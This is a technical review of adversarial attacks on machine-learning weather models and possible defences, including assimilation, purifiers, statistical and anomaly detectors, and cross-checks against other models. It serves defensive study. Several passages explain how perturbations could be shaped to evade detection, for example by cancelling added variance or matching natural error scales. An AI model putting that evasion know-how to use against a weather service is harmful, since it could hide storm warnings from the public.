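where x̃ is the suspect analysis, σ is the assumed size of the contamination and p(x) is the probability of x according to a generative model of past weather. One term keeps x close to the suspect data and the other favours plausible states. The 4D-Var formula has the same structure, with observations as the data and a short forecast as the guide to what is plausible.

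The short forecast is a much stricter guide. For a single temperature, 4D-Var reduces to

analysis = b + K(y − b), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

where b is the short forecast, y the observation and σ_o the observation's expected error. If σ_b is 1 K and σ_o is 2 K, then K is 0.2, and a false reading moves the analysis by a fifth of the falsehood. A purifier compares the temperature with the whole range of past weather instead. If that range has a standard deviation of 10 K and the assumed contamination is 0.07 K, the same formula keeps 99.995% of the perturbation. Whatever a purifier removes, it has to remove because variables or places fail to fit together, such as winds that do not match the pressure field.

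Several research groups have combined assimilation with autoencoders. Melinc and Zaplotnik (2023), in *3D-Var Data Assimilation using a Variational Autoencoder*, began with a single field, the temperature at 850 hPa. They used 3D-Var, a simpler relative of 4D-Var that treats all observations as simultaneous. Their method encodes the short forecast as a latent vector z_b, then looks for the vector z that minimises

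(z − z_b)ᵀ B_z⁻¹ (z − z_b) + (y − H(D(z)))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(D(z)))

where D is the decoder and B_z contains the expected errors of the latent numbers. The decoded result is the analysis. It always lies on the learned manifold, and unlike a plain autoencoder, the method also checks it against observations and a recent forecast.

Melinc and colleagues later extended the method to 20 weather variables and tested it with single simulated observations. In one test, the observed height of the 500 hPa surface over Ljubljana was 30 m greater than in the short forecast. The system created a complete weather pattern, with warmer air below and winds circulating around the new high in the correct direction. The change persisted through a 48-hour forecast.

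Meteorologists want this behaviour because a true observation should improve the variables around it, but it also means that assimilation can turn one false reading into a consistent and believable weather pattern. The size of this effect depends on the error estimates. When Melinc and colleagues replaced B_z based on long-term statistics with one based on ECMWF's ensemble for that day, the same reading had about a fifth of the effect. Accurate daily error estimates therefore also help defend against false readings, but ensembles often understate the uncertainty, which gives true observations too little weight as well.

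Fan, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning in Latent Space*, went furthest towards a working system. They assimilated real balloon and surface observations into a global state of 69 fields. Against withheld observations, their temperatures were only 0.09 K less accurate than ERA5's, even though ERA5 had used far more data. But for some variables, forecasts from these analyses lost accuracy quickly in the first few steps. They suspect this happened because the analyses differed from the ERA5 data used to train the forecast model, a mismatch that any method of cleaning the analysis could also introduce.

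*VAE-Var* (2024) trains its autoencoder on the errors of short forecasts instead of on weather states. This may suit a defender better, because a perturbation of 0.07σ_b, though small, is larger relative to typical short-forecast errors than to the variability of the weather.

Other systems use diffusion models. DiffDA (2024) generates an analysis by removing noise while steering the result towards a forecast and scattered observations. Appa works similarly, using latent vectors. FlowDA (2026) produces analyses quickly with flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. ForcingDAS (2026) can estimate the current state or reconstruct past ones with the same trained model. Fan and colleagues object that such methods lack a rigorous way to weigh observations against the short forecast. This is a serious gap for a defender because that weight determines how far a false source can move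 the analysis.

All these systems are designed for accuracy. Melinc and colleagues and Fan and colleagues did not test theirs against an attacker, and there seem to be no published attack tests of the others. ForcingDAS has the word "robust" in its full title, but its global test measures accuracy against ERA5 and starts from six past states known to be clean, which a service under attack could not count on having.

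### Whether perturbations lie off the manifold

Autoencoders and purifiers protect a forecast only if the perturbation moves the analysis away from states that real weather produces. There is some evidence that standard attacks on weather models do this. In their 219 cases of extreme rain, Ueyama and colleagues also recorded the values inside GenCast's network as it removed noise. In the later denoising steps, the values for the attacked input diverged sharply from those for the real weather, both in the target region and elsewhere. A cleaner might be able to undo changes with such an unnatural effect.

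Froelich and Engelke (2026) presented evidence for the same conclusion in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* at the assembly of the European Geosciences Union (EGU). They applied standard attacks to the quarter-degree operational version of GraphCast. The attacks effectively controlled the tracks of tropical cyclones, but the forecast storms lacked realistic gradients of temperature, wind and the height of pressure surfaces. GraphCast's forecasts are already somewhat blurred, and the attacks blurred them further. A version of GraphCast fine-tuned to preserve small-scale detail had the same problem.

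This is a conference abstract without figures, and it describes the forecast, whereas a cleaner works on the analysis. An analysis that leads to a blurred cyclone could itself look normal. The blurring also may not be a lasting weakness of attacks. Froelich and Engelke want realistic synthetic cyclones for research, so they are looking for ways to remove it, and an attacker could use the same improvements.

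The route into the system matters too. If somebody alters the analysis after assimilation, a cryptographic signature on the file reveals the change at no cost in forecast skill. Cleaning is therefore mainly of interest when the tampering happens earlier, in the observations. In the textbook linear case, false readings that differ from the true ones by Δy change the analysis by

Δx = B Hᵀ (H B Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ Δy

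where H is now a matrix. Because B comes first on the right-hand side, Δx is always a combination of patterns that B treats as ordinary forecast errors. These are mostly broad, with winds and pressure roughly in balance. Assimilation thus removes much of the unnatural detail that a cleaner is good at removing, and the part that gets through already resembles weather. Cleaners may look best in tests that alter the analysis directly, as the GenCast attack does, and do much less against false observations.

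### When the attacker searches only among plausible states

Ueyama and colleagues come close to testing this case, although they present their work as research on controlling the weather. They have GenCast generate the state from noise and nudge it towards less rain during denoising, rather than adding changes to a finished state. They omit the nudge in the final step. The result stays closer to the states GenCast would normally generate, and the guidance scale sets the strength of the nudge.

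| Method | Reduction in target rain | Extreme-rain points brought below the threshold | Error caused elsewhere (RMSE, relative to the standard attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 95% | 100% | 1 |
| Guided, scale 1,000 | 31% | 78% | 0.06 |
| Guided, scale 5,000 | 72% | 99.7% | 0.16 |
| Guided, scale 7,500 | 80% | 100% | 0.19 |
| Guided, scale 10,000 | 85% | 100% | 0.22 |

At a scale of 7,500, the guided method removed every extreme-rain point, just as the standard attack did, while disturbing the rest of the globe about a fifth as much. It also changed the input less than the standard attack at every setting, and in the examples shown, its changes transferred better to GraphCast. Restricting the search to plausible states therefore weakened the attack somewhat, but it could still hide a flood warning.

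The experiment covers only a 12-hour forecast and alters a state that GenCast had predicted. It also measures plausibility partly from GenCast's internal values, so the altered states might score as less plausible with a different model. Nobody has reported passing the altered states through a purifier. A purifier trained on the same ERA5 data would probably leave much of the change in place, since a similar model produced them.

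Some of these changes may be physically correct, meaning that the real atmosphere would also produce less rain from the altered state. That state is then wrong only because it does not match today's weather. A cleaner that compares the analysis with past weather cannot correct that error, but assimilation can if the service has enough observations from sources the attacker does not control.

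## Detecting anomalous inputs

Detecting a manipulated analysis is easier than repairing one, because the defender only has to decide whether something is wrong. Detection also doesn't reduce forecast skill on days without an alarm. Weather services have long screened their observations for faults, but they designed those checks to catch broken instruments rather than attacks. The published evidence on detecting attacks consists of an idealised calculation for GenCast and one test on a small weather model.

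### How weather services screen observations

A weather service first compares each observation y with H(b), the reading that the short forecast implies. Meteorologists call the difference the departure. If σ_o is the usual error of the observation and σ_b that of the short forecast, honest departures have a standard deviation of

√(σ_o² + σ_b²)

The background check rejects an observation that differs from the short forecast by several times the expected amount. It catches broken sensors, wrong units and misreported positions. A second check compares the observation with its neighbours, which helps where the short forecast is unreliable.

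Neither check is likely to stop a computed perturbation. In the earlier example, σ_b is 1 K, σ_o is 2 K, and the analysis moves by a fifth of any error added to a reading. Genuine readings then depart from the background with a standard deviation of 2.24 K. To shift the analysis by 0.07 K, the attacker has to change a reading by only 0.35 K, but a background check set at four standard deviations would flag only departures of about 9 K or more. The false reading would also pass the neighbour check if the attacker altered the neighbouring readings consistently.

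During data assimilation, variational quality control reduces each reading's weight in proportion to the probability that the reading is a gross error. Suppose that 1% of readings are gross errors, spread evenly within five σ_o of the truth. A reading two σ_o from the emerging analysis then keeps 98% of its weight, one at three σ_o keeps 81%, and one at four σ_o keeps 12%. This method suits isolated large errors, but a shift of 0.35 K would hardly affect a reading's weight.

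ECMWF found this version too strict in real storms, where correct observations often differ greatly from the short forecast. *On the Use of a Huber Norm for Observation Quality Control in the ECMWF 4D-Var* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2015) describes its replacement for in situ observations, such as those from weather stations and balloons. Under the new rule, an outlier's influence on the analysis stops growing beyond a certain distance but does not fall to zero. This let ECMWF relax the background check as well, and analyses of intense cyclones improved. The change also gives a large false reading more influence than before.

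### Rejecting observations that harmed the forecast

Some readings look normal and still make the forecast worse. Hotta, Chen and colleagues (2017) developed a method for finding them in *Proactive QC*. It waits six hours for the next analysis, which serves as the best available record of what happened, and then compares two forecasts for that time. One started from the analysis under examination and the other from the analysis before it. If e₀ and e₋₆ are their errors, the effect of the observations that arrived in between is

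‖e₀‖² − ‖e₋₆‖²

A positive value means that the observations made the forecast worse. The method uses an ensemble of short forecasts to determine how strongly each observation influenced the result, then divides the total among them. The service then removes the most harmful observations and repeats the analysis and the forecast.

Hotta and colleagues tested this on a lower-resolution version of the US National Weather Service's global forecasting system. Judging the observations after six hours gave much the same results as judging them after 24 hours, and removing the harmful ones improved forecasts for five days and beyond.

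Proactive quality control could help a defender because it judges observations by their effect on the forecast, however ordinary they look. But it can act only after the first forecast has gone out. It also measures harm with a physics-based model, in which a perturbation computed for GenCast may have very little effect. A weather service could measure harm with the learned model instead, but a six-hour forecast may not yet show damage that the attacker planned for day two. If the attack continues, the next analysis also contains false readings, so it is a poor standard for judging the forecast. Nobody seems to have tested the method against an attacker.

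### The chi-square test on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues ask whether a statistical test could detect their perturbations in the analysis itself. They model the natural error as Gaussian noise with variance σ_b², and an attack as an independent perturbation that adds ε² to that variance. A chi-square test for variance flags the analysis if the errors across all grid points and variables are too spread out to be due to chance.

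The assumptions favour the defender, since the natural noise has the same variance every day and the defender knows that variance exactly. To apply the test literally, the defender would also need to know the true state of the atmosphere, because the test uses the difference between that state and the analysis.

For each target, the researchers estimated the smallest perturbation that would produce an extreme forecast and the probability that the test would detect it. They did the same for the two older attacks, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, which they allowed to exceed the perturbation budget where necessary.

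| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| GenCast attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The older attacks are easy to detect because they need much larger perturbations. Imgrund and colleagues conclude from the last row that statistical detection is not a viable defence.

### How the result depends on the alarm threshold

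A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which the paper does not report. A test of this kind detects an attack at least as often as it raises a false alarm, so the paper's detection rate of 0.20% for rain implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.2%.

The formula for the test's power gives a closer estimate. With five million independent values, the measured variance has a relative standard error of √(2/5,000,000), or about 0.063%. A 0.08% rise in total noise raises the variance by 0.16%, or about 2.5 standard errors. The table applies this calculation to several false-alarm rates for a service that makes four analyses a day, or 1,460 a year. None of these figures appear in the paper.

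| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Wind or temperature, 0.08% | Rain, 0.05% | Any target, full 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 a year | 81% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15 a year | 58% | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3 in two years | 29% | 7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 137 years | 3% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

The last row reproduces the published rates almost exactly, but this is not proof, because the calculation uses average noise levels and individual attacks need more or less noise. If the percentages were instead increases in variance, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give a detection rate of about 3.4% for wind, but roughly 1% for rain at the 0.05% level. Under either reading, the published rates describe a very strict test. A service willing to investigate one or two alarms a month would catch more than half of the wind and temperature attacks under the same ideal conditions.

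The published rates apply to the weakest perturbation that makes a forecast extreme. This test would detect almost all full-budget perturbations.

All of this assumes that the percentages describe the rise in total noise. If we read the budget literally, even the full perturbation would raise the variance by only about six millionths, and the test would flag attacks barely more often than it flags clean analyses.

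### Why the variance test would fail in practice

Detection is much harder in real conditions. Nobody knows the true state, so a service would have to test the difference between the analysis and the short forecast. The variance of that difference changes with the season, the weather and the observations available. If it normally varied by 5% from day to day, the service could not detect a rise of 0.16%.

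Natural errors at neighbouring points also resemble one another, so five million values contain far fewer independent ones. If only 50,000 were independent, the 0.08% attack would shift the result by a quarter of a standard error, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 8% of such attacks.

An attacker who can reproduce the short forecast can also cancel the variance that the perturbation adds, by moving every value of the analysis 0.08% of the way towards that forecast. This extra change is tiny compared with the perturbation. Imgrund and colleagues are therefore right that a variance test would not protect a weather service, but their calculation does not rule out other kinds of detection.

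### Using the pattern of the errors

A variance test does not depend on where the errors are, so shuffling them among the grid points would not change its result, even though the shuffled errors would look nothing like those of a real analysis.

A made-up example shows how much information this discards. Suppose the finest tenth of spatial patterns contains only 0.1% of the natural error variance, because real errors are mostly large-scale. A perturbation of 0.04σ_b, spread evenly over all patterns, raises the total variance by 0.16%, but it raises the variance within the finest tenth by 16%, or about 80 standard errors. Testing each scale separately would easily detect this. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to give the perturbation the same mix of scales as natural error, which restricts the search and might require a larger perturbation.

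A defender who knew the exact pattern could do better still by measuring how much of it the analysis contains. If natural errors were independent, the same perturbation would then stand out by 89 standard deviations. The defender doesn't know the pattern, but does know that it has to change the forecast, which is a reason to compare forecasts as well as inputs.

Testing each instrument separately, before assimilation mixes its readings with the rest, should also help. If one satellite has 10% of the combined weight in the analysis, its readings have to change by about 0.4 K to move the analysis by 0.04 K. With σ_b and σ_o again at 1 K and 2 K, this raises the variance of the satellite's departures by about 3%, or seven standard errors for 100,000 independent readings. At a weight of 1%, the readings would have to change by 4 K, which would double the standard deviation of the departures.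 Weather services already monitor such statistics to find failing sensors. They can also compare the whole distribution of departures with that of previous weeks, for instance using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

These figures are only illustrative. An instrument's errors also vary with cloud, surface and season, and an attacker who controls the satellite can smooth out some of the natural noise before adding the perturbation. Even so, the calculation is a reason to look for tampering at the instrument, where the changes have to be larger.

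### Detectors trained on past weather

An out-of-distribution detector learns what normal inputs look like and gives each new input a score for how unusual it is. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is a list of features describing the input, μ is their average and Σ contains their variances and correlations. The distance measures how many standard deviations the input is from the average, allowing for features that normally vary together. For example, warm air might score as unusual when pressure is high but not when it is low.

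A global analysis is too large for the full calculation. With five million values, Σ would have over 12 trillion distinct entries, and 39 years of six-hourly ERA5 data provide only about 57,000 examples from which to estimate them. A practical detector has to reduce the analysis to a much shorter list of features, and it will miss any change that doesn't affect those features. In image classification, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses the classifier's internal values as features.

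Another score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which should be larger for inputs unlike the training data. Published errors suggest that this score could miss small perturbations. The autoencoder in LaDCast reconstructs temperature at 850 hPa with an error of 0.65 K. An independent perturbation of 0.07 K would raise the measured error to only 0.654 K, even if the autoencoder removed all of it. The error probably varies by more than this 0.004 K increase from one day to the next.

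A generative model can also estimate the likelihood of an input directly, but the estimate can mislead. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the kinds of photographs they were trained on. The models gave simple, smooth images high likelihoods regardless of content. A weather model trained in the same way might rate an unusually calm atmosphere as more likely than any ordinary day.

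All three scores compare the input with the whole range of past weather, a weakness they share with purifiers. A detector trained on the differences between analyses and short forecasts would use a much narrower standard, and the assimilation method *VAE-Var* already contains most of what such a detector needs.

A detector can also check whether the input satisfies known physical relationships, which Imgrund and colleagues suggest because their attack does not enforce them. For example, the distance between two pressure surfaces depends on the average temperature of the air between them. Warming the layer from 850 to 500 hPa by 0.04 K should raise its thickness by about 0.6 m. If the attacker changes the temperature but not the heights, the thickness no longer matches the temperature. But real analyses do not satisfy such relationships perfectly either, and with only a few pressure levels,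 the estimate of the average temperature may be off by more than 0.04 K. A useful check would have to combine many small mismatches across the globe.

### Smooth perturbations can still be large

Some attacks include measures to avoid detection. WAAPO, the attack in *Forecasting Fails*, can restrict its changes to chosen variables and regions. It also adds two penalties to the attacker's objective. One penalizes values in the altered input or the resulting forecast that exceed their usual maximum. The other penalizes fields whose total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring points, exceeds its normal level. The second penalty makes the changes blend into their surroundings instead of leaving a visible patch on the map.

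The paper calls these perturbations imperceptible, partly because they are smaller overall than random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in all 20 variables. When the attack alters only near-surface temperature, the perturbation has 56.5% of the length of that noise, but it is concentrated in one variable instead of spread over 20. By the paper's definition of length, the typical change in temperature is therefore 0.565 × 0.3 × √20, or about 0.76 standard deviations, which is roughly 15 K. The version confined to South America has 10.5% of the noise's length but covers only about 60,000 grid points, so it changes the temperature there by roughly 12 K.

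A routine comparison with the short-range forecast should reveal changes of that size immediately. *Forecasting Fails* does not test any detector, and its smoothness penalty mainly makes the attack harder for a person to see on a map. Changing temperature but not wind or pressure also creates an inconsistency that a physical consistency check could detect.

### FABLE and the only test of detectors

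FABLE takes more care to preserve the statistics of the input. It uses a Haar wavelet transform, which replaces two neighbouring values a and b with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The first number describes the broad pattern and the second describes the fine detail. Splitting the input this way along latitude, longitude and time produces eight bands. FABLE penalises changes to the coarser bands more heavily than changes to the finer ones, so most of the perturbation goes into fine detail.

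Deng and colleagues measure realism by how closely neighbouring places resemble each other (Moran's I) and how closely successive times resemble each other (temporal autocorrelation). Broad patterns dominate both measures, so fine changes hardly affect them. For a version of FourCastNet that predicts only near-surface temperature on a coarse grid of 5.6 degrees, FABLE changed the input by an average of about 0.18 K. Two standard attacks, ALA and TAAOWPF, changed it by about 0.44 K and disturbed the temporal autocorrelation more than twice as much. The spatial measure was nearly the same for all three. However, FABLE was less accurate, with about five times ALA's error in the target region.

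The same study seems to contain the only published test of anomaly detectors on attacked weather inputs. The researchers calculated statistics for each wavelet band and gave them to three standard detectors. The PCA detector flags inputs that depart from the main patterns in the data. Local Outlier Factor flags inputs in unusually sparse neighbourhoods. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags inputs that are separated from the rest after only a few splits.

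| Detector | FABLE inputs flagged | Flagged inputs that were really attacked | Clean inputs flagged, if half of all inputs were clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 7% | 66% | 4% |
| Local Outlier Factor | 53% | 64% | 30% |
| Isolation Forest | 95% | 65% | 51% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that detection requires a more sophisticated method such as Isolation Forest. That method looks much less attractive given the last column, which follows from the other two. If clean and attacked inputs were equally common in the test, Isolation Forest also flagged half of the clean ones, which would mean about 750 false alarms a year. If 65% of the inputs were attacked, it had no value as a detector, because it flagged clean and attacked inputs equally often.

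A detector should be judged by how many attacks it catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate, because lowering its threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs. If we assume an even split and bell-shaped scores of equal spread, Isolation Forest would catch roughly a quarter of the FABLE inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This estimate extrapolates from one point, and Deng and colleagues could replace it with a measurement by publishing the full curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate.

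All three detectors caught every input altered with random noise. But that noise changed the temperature by about 3.6 K on average, some 20 times as much as FABLE did, so the comparison does not show whether the detectors caught the noise because of its size or its structure.

FABLE could also have been harder to detect. Deng and colleagues ran the detectors on attacks that used the weaker of two penalties on wavelet changes. In a separate experiment on North American temperatures, making the penalty ten times stronger reduced the average change to the input by about four fifths, while the error in the target region grew by only 17%. However, the detectors used a single variable on a coarse grid and had no short forecast for comparison. A weather service would have more data and a better idea of what the input should look like.

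### What false alarms cost

An alarm alone is weak evidence of an attack, even when the detector works well. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service with 1,460 analyses a year gets about 15 false alarms. If one attack occurs each year and the detector catches 58% of attacks, only about one alarm in 26 is real. With one attack every ten years, the proportion falls to about one in 250.

Using several detectors together produces more false alarms than using one. Twenty independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would flag 18% of all analyses, or about 266 a year. To keep the total to one false alarm a year, each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 29,000. At that setting, the ideal variance test would catch about 7% of the wind attacks instead of 58%.

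The number of alarms a service can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Withholding a forecast 15 times a year would be unacceptable, but the service could easily run an extra forecast that often, or repeat the analysis without data from a suspect satellite. If these responses were automatic, the detector could be much more sensitive. The service could also combine evidence over time, because an attacker has to keep up the deception in successive forecasts. Under the ideal assumptions, combining four consecutive analyses doubles the signal of a 0.08% attack from 2.5 to 5 standard errors.

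Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for anomalies, along with ordinary security measures such as access management. They note that the EU AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because national governments are responsible for issuing warnings. They suggest that weather services consider voluntarily adopting requirements similar to the act's rules for high-risk systems, which must have measures to detect and respond to adversarial inputs.

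### Record-breaking weather

The arithmetic above assumes that false alarms fall on random days, but they would cluster around unusual weather, because a detector trained on the past cannot easily distinguish manipulated data from unprecedented weather. Imgrund and colleagues raise the same objection to anomaly detection. A weather service that distrusted its input whenever an alarm sounded would therefore do so most often before the most important storms.

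Learned models may forecast poorly when they encounter weather unlike their training data. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data with Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, then tested them on Category 5 storms. The version trained without strong cyclones from any region could not forecast these storms accurately, although its average accuracy for global weather was about equal to that of a version trained on all the data.

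The study did not test detectors, but it suggests that an alarm before a record storm can be useful even when nobody has tampered with the data, because the model may be outside the range where its forecasts are reliable. Forecasters should therefore consult other models and keep the observations that triggered the alarm.

The experiment also suggests a way to reduce such alarms. When Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model retained some skill for Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from those elsewhere. A detector could likewise compare a storm with similar storms around the world instead of with the local record. Comparing it with the short forecast should also help, since a hurricane that existed six hours earlier would already be in that forecast. Rapidly strengthening storms would still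 set off alarms, because their observations can differ sharply from even a good short forecast.

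## Checking forecasts against ensembles and other models

A perturbation that passes every test of the input still has to change the forecast, so a forecaster can look for it by comparing forecasts for the same time. This only helps if the attack has not also changed the other forecasts. Nobody seems to have tested such a check against an attack on a weather model, so the detection rates below are calculated rather than measured. The evidence comes from ordinary forecast errors and from experiments that transferred altered initial conditions between learned weather models.

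| Check | What the forecasts share | When to raise an alarm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, several analyses | The model and much of the satellite data | Forecasts from one analysis stand apart from the rest | Extra learned forecasts, access to other centres' analyses |
| Several learned models, one analysis | The analysis and most of the training data | One model is unusually far from the median of the others | Minutes per model |
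| Physics-based forecast beside the learned one | The observations and often the analysis | The difference exceeds a limit set from past forecasts | Little if the service already runs both, otherwise a supercomputer |
| Successive forecasts for the same time | The model and older observations | The forecast jumps or drifts unusually far | Almost nothing |
| Analysis from trusted observations only | The model and the trusted sources | The forecast differs unusually from the one using all data | A second data assimilation system |

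### Random draws from one analysis

A GenCast ensemble is a poor check on a manipulated analysis because its members all start from that analysis and differ only in their random noise. The attack draws new noise at each of its 50 optimisation steps, which favours perturbations that work for most draws. Imgrund and colleagues judged success by the median of five members, so at least three forecasts had to shift for an attack to succeed. Running 50 members from the same altered analysis would estimate the false outcome more precisely.

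The spread of the members might still help detect the attack, since the attack's objective does not include it. However, an attacker could add it, and Imgrund and colleagues do not report the spread. Adding random noise to the analysis, as Almeida and colleagues did to create their ensembles, also leaves the perturbation δ in every copy. This method helps only where averaging over noisy inputs would help.

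### One model, several analyses

Starting the ensemble members from different analyses is a better check. Several weather centres produce their own global analyses, so a forecaster could run ten GenCast members from each of five analyses. An alarm would sound if the average forecast from one analysis was further from the other four than on, say, 99.9% of past days. The centres' analyses have slightly different biases, which the forecaster should subtract before making the comparison.

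The protection depends on where the attacker tampers with the data. Tampering with one centre's finished analysis affects only ten of the 50 members. False readings from a satellite reach every centre that uses it, though each centre weights them differently and combines them with a different short forecast. An ensemble of analyses that one centre makes by adding random errors to the same observations gives much less protection, because the false readings enter every member with about the same weight.

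### Several learned models, one analysis

Running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS beside GenCast takes little compute, but all four models receive the perturbation δ and were trained largely on the same ERA5 data. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, attacks that removed 95% of the target rain from GenCast's 12-hour forecast also removed 48% from GraphCast's. In a similar experiment without an attack, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that initial conditions optimised to improve GraphCast's accuracy cut its day-four error by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%.

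An attacker who knows about the check can optimise against all the models together. Mahendran and colleagues argue, but did not test, that this is harder because each added model rules out some perturbations. In some cases, there may be no perturbation left that is small enough to pass as natural noise. In others, the models may disagree more than usual, which would give the forecaster reason to be less confident.

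The closest evidence comes from Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. For 36 dates in 2017, they adjusted GraphCast's initial conditions to bring its ten-day forecasts closer to what happened. In one version, they accepted a change only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast.

| Reduction in forecast error | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
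|---|---|---|
| Optimised for GraphCast only | 79% | 14% |
| Each change had to help both models | 31% | 21% |

In the first stage of the search, only 17% of the proposed changes helped both models, while 45% helped GraphCast alone. This supports Mahendran and colleagues, since Pangu-Weather ruled out most of the changes that worked on GraphCast. But the changes that helped both had a large effect on each model. An attacker might also do better than these figures suggest, because the search adjusted GraphCast's weights along with the initial conditions and used Pangu-Weather only to accept or reject changes, not to compute them.

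A simple calculation shows how slowly the protection grows with the number of models. Suppose m models respond linearly and are equally sensitive, and a perturbation computed for one of them has a fraction c of its effect on each of the others. To move all the forecasts by the full amount, the attacker needs a perturbation larger by a factor of

√( m / (1 + (m − 1)c) )

The table uses c = 0 for unrelated models, 0.18 from Vonich and Hakim's ratio of 14% to 79%, and 0.5 from the rain experiment.

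| Effect that carries over | 2 models | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 3.16 | No limit |
| 0.18 | 1.30 | 1.49 | 1.95 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |

On the more likely reading of the GenCast budget, the limit is about 1.8 times the average perturbation needed to produce an extreme wind or temperature forecast. Four unrelated models would use up that margin, as would six models with c = 0.18, but no number of models with c = 0.5 would. The attacker also doesn't need to move every model fully, only far enough to avoid an alarm. Adding one very different model is therefore better than adding several similar ones.

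### A physics-based forecast beside the learned one

Among the models available for comparison, a physics-based model differs most from a learned one. If both start from the same analysis, the perturbation δ reaches both, but the physics-based model should not share faults that the neural network acquired in training. It is unknown how much of the effect of a perturbation made for GenCast carries over to a physics-based model.

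An attacker would also find it hard to include a physics-based model in the search. Vonich and Hakim's accept-or-reject method needs no derivatives, so in principle it would work with such a model, but they tried 400 changes for each date, one after another. If each physics-based forecast took five minutes, the search would take about 33 hours, and by then several newer analyses would have replaced the one under attack.

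Imgrund and colleagues discuss a limited form of this check, which they call selective verification. The service relies on the learned model and consults a physics-based one only when the learned model predicts extreme weather. They consider this an insufficient defence for two reasons. If an attacker has hidden a storm, the learned model predicts nothing extreme, so the service doesn't check the forecast. If the two models disagree about a predicted storm, the learned model may be right, because such models have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

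A service can largely solve the problem of hidden storms by comparing every learned forecast with a physics-based one, or by investigating whenever either model predicts extreme weather. A storm would then stay hidden only if the physics-based forecast missed it too. ECMWF already runs both kinds of model every day, so either check would add little expense. A service that adopted learned models to avoid paying for a physics-based one would lose that saving.

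It is still hard to decide which model is right, because neither learned nor physics-based models are consistently more accurate. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compared forecasts of record-breaking heat three days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model did better at the highest temperatures when scored against ERA5, but the learned models did better after the researchers allowed for errors in the reference data. Physics-based models did better on Typhoon Khanun, which turned suddenly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) gives an average track error of 181 km for Pangu-Weather over forecasts of one to five days, against 152 km for global physics-based models and 115 km for regional ones.

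Disagreement between the learned and physics-based forecasts is therefore a reason to investigate, not to switch automatically to the physics-based one. Imgrund and colleagues are right that running two models side by side is not conclusive, but their objections are much weaker against a check that runs with every forecast and only starts an investigation.

The choice of physics-based model also matters. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, combined temperature forecasts for sites in the United Kingdom from the Met Office's high-resolution regional ensemble and two ECMWF ensembles, one physics-based and one learned. Blending the Met Office ensemble with either ECMWF ensemble gave better results than blending the two ECMWF ensembles with each other. They explain that the two ECMWF systems "are not very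 diverse". A service that checks one ECMWF ensemble against the other may therefore have less independent evidence than it seems.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Two honest forecasts also differ, and the threshold has to allow for this. If their typical errors are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between those errors is ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is

s = √( e₁² + e₂² − 2ρe₁e₂ )

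For example, if both systems have a typical error of 2 °C when forecasting a city's temperature two days ahead, and ρ is 0.5, then s is also 2 °C. If the service compares the two forecasts for 1,000 cities four times a day, it makes 1.46 million comparisons a year. This example also assumes that the differences follow a bell curve.

The GenCast study can supply the attack size. Its full perturbation budget raised the forecast temperature by 24.6 °C. If the response is linear, the smaller perturbation that is just large enough to produce an extreme forecast raises it by about 14 °C. A shift of only 4 °C could still hide a heat wave if the true forecast is just above the service's warning threshold. The last four columns show the share of attacks that the check misses when different fractions of the shift carry over to the second system.

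| Threshold | False alarms a year | 24.6 °C, half carries over | 14 °C, none carries over | 14 °C, half carries over | 4 °C, none carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 3,900 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 31% | 84% |
| 8 °C | 90 | 2% | 0.1% | 69% | 98% |
| 10 °C | 1 | 13% | 2% | 93% | 99.9% |

The check is very good at catching a large fabrication that affects only one system. It is poor when half the shift carries over to the other system, and nearly useless against a small change that pushes a forecast across a warning level. Comparing averages for 20 regions instead of 1,000 cities would cut false alarms by a factor of 50 at the same relative threshold, so the service could use a stricter one. The service should set the threshold from its own archive, because real differences are extreme more often than a bell curve predicts.

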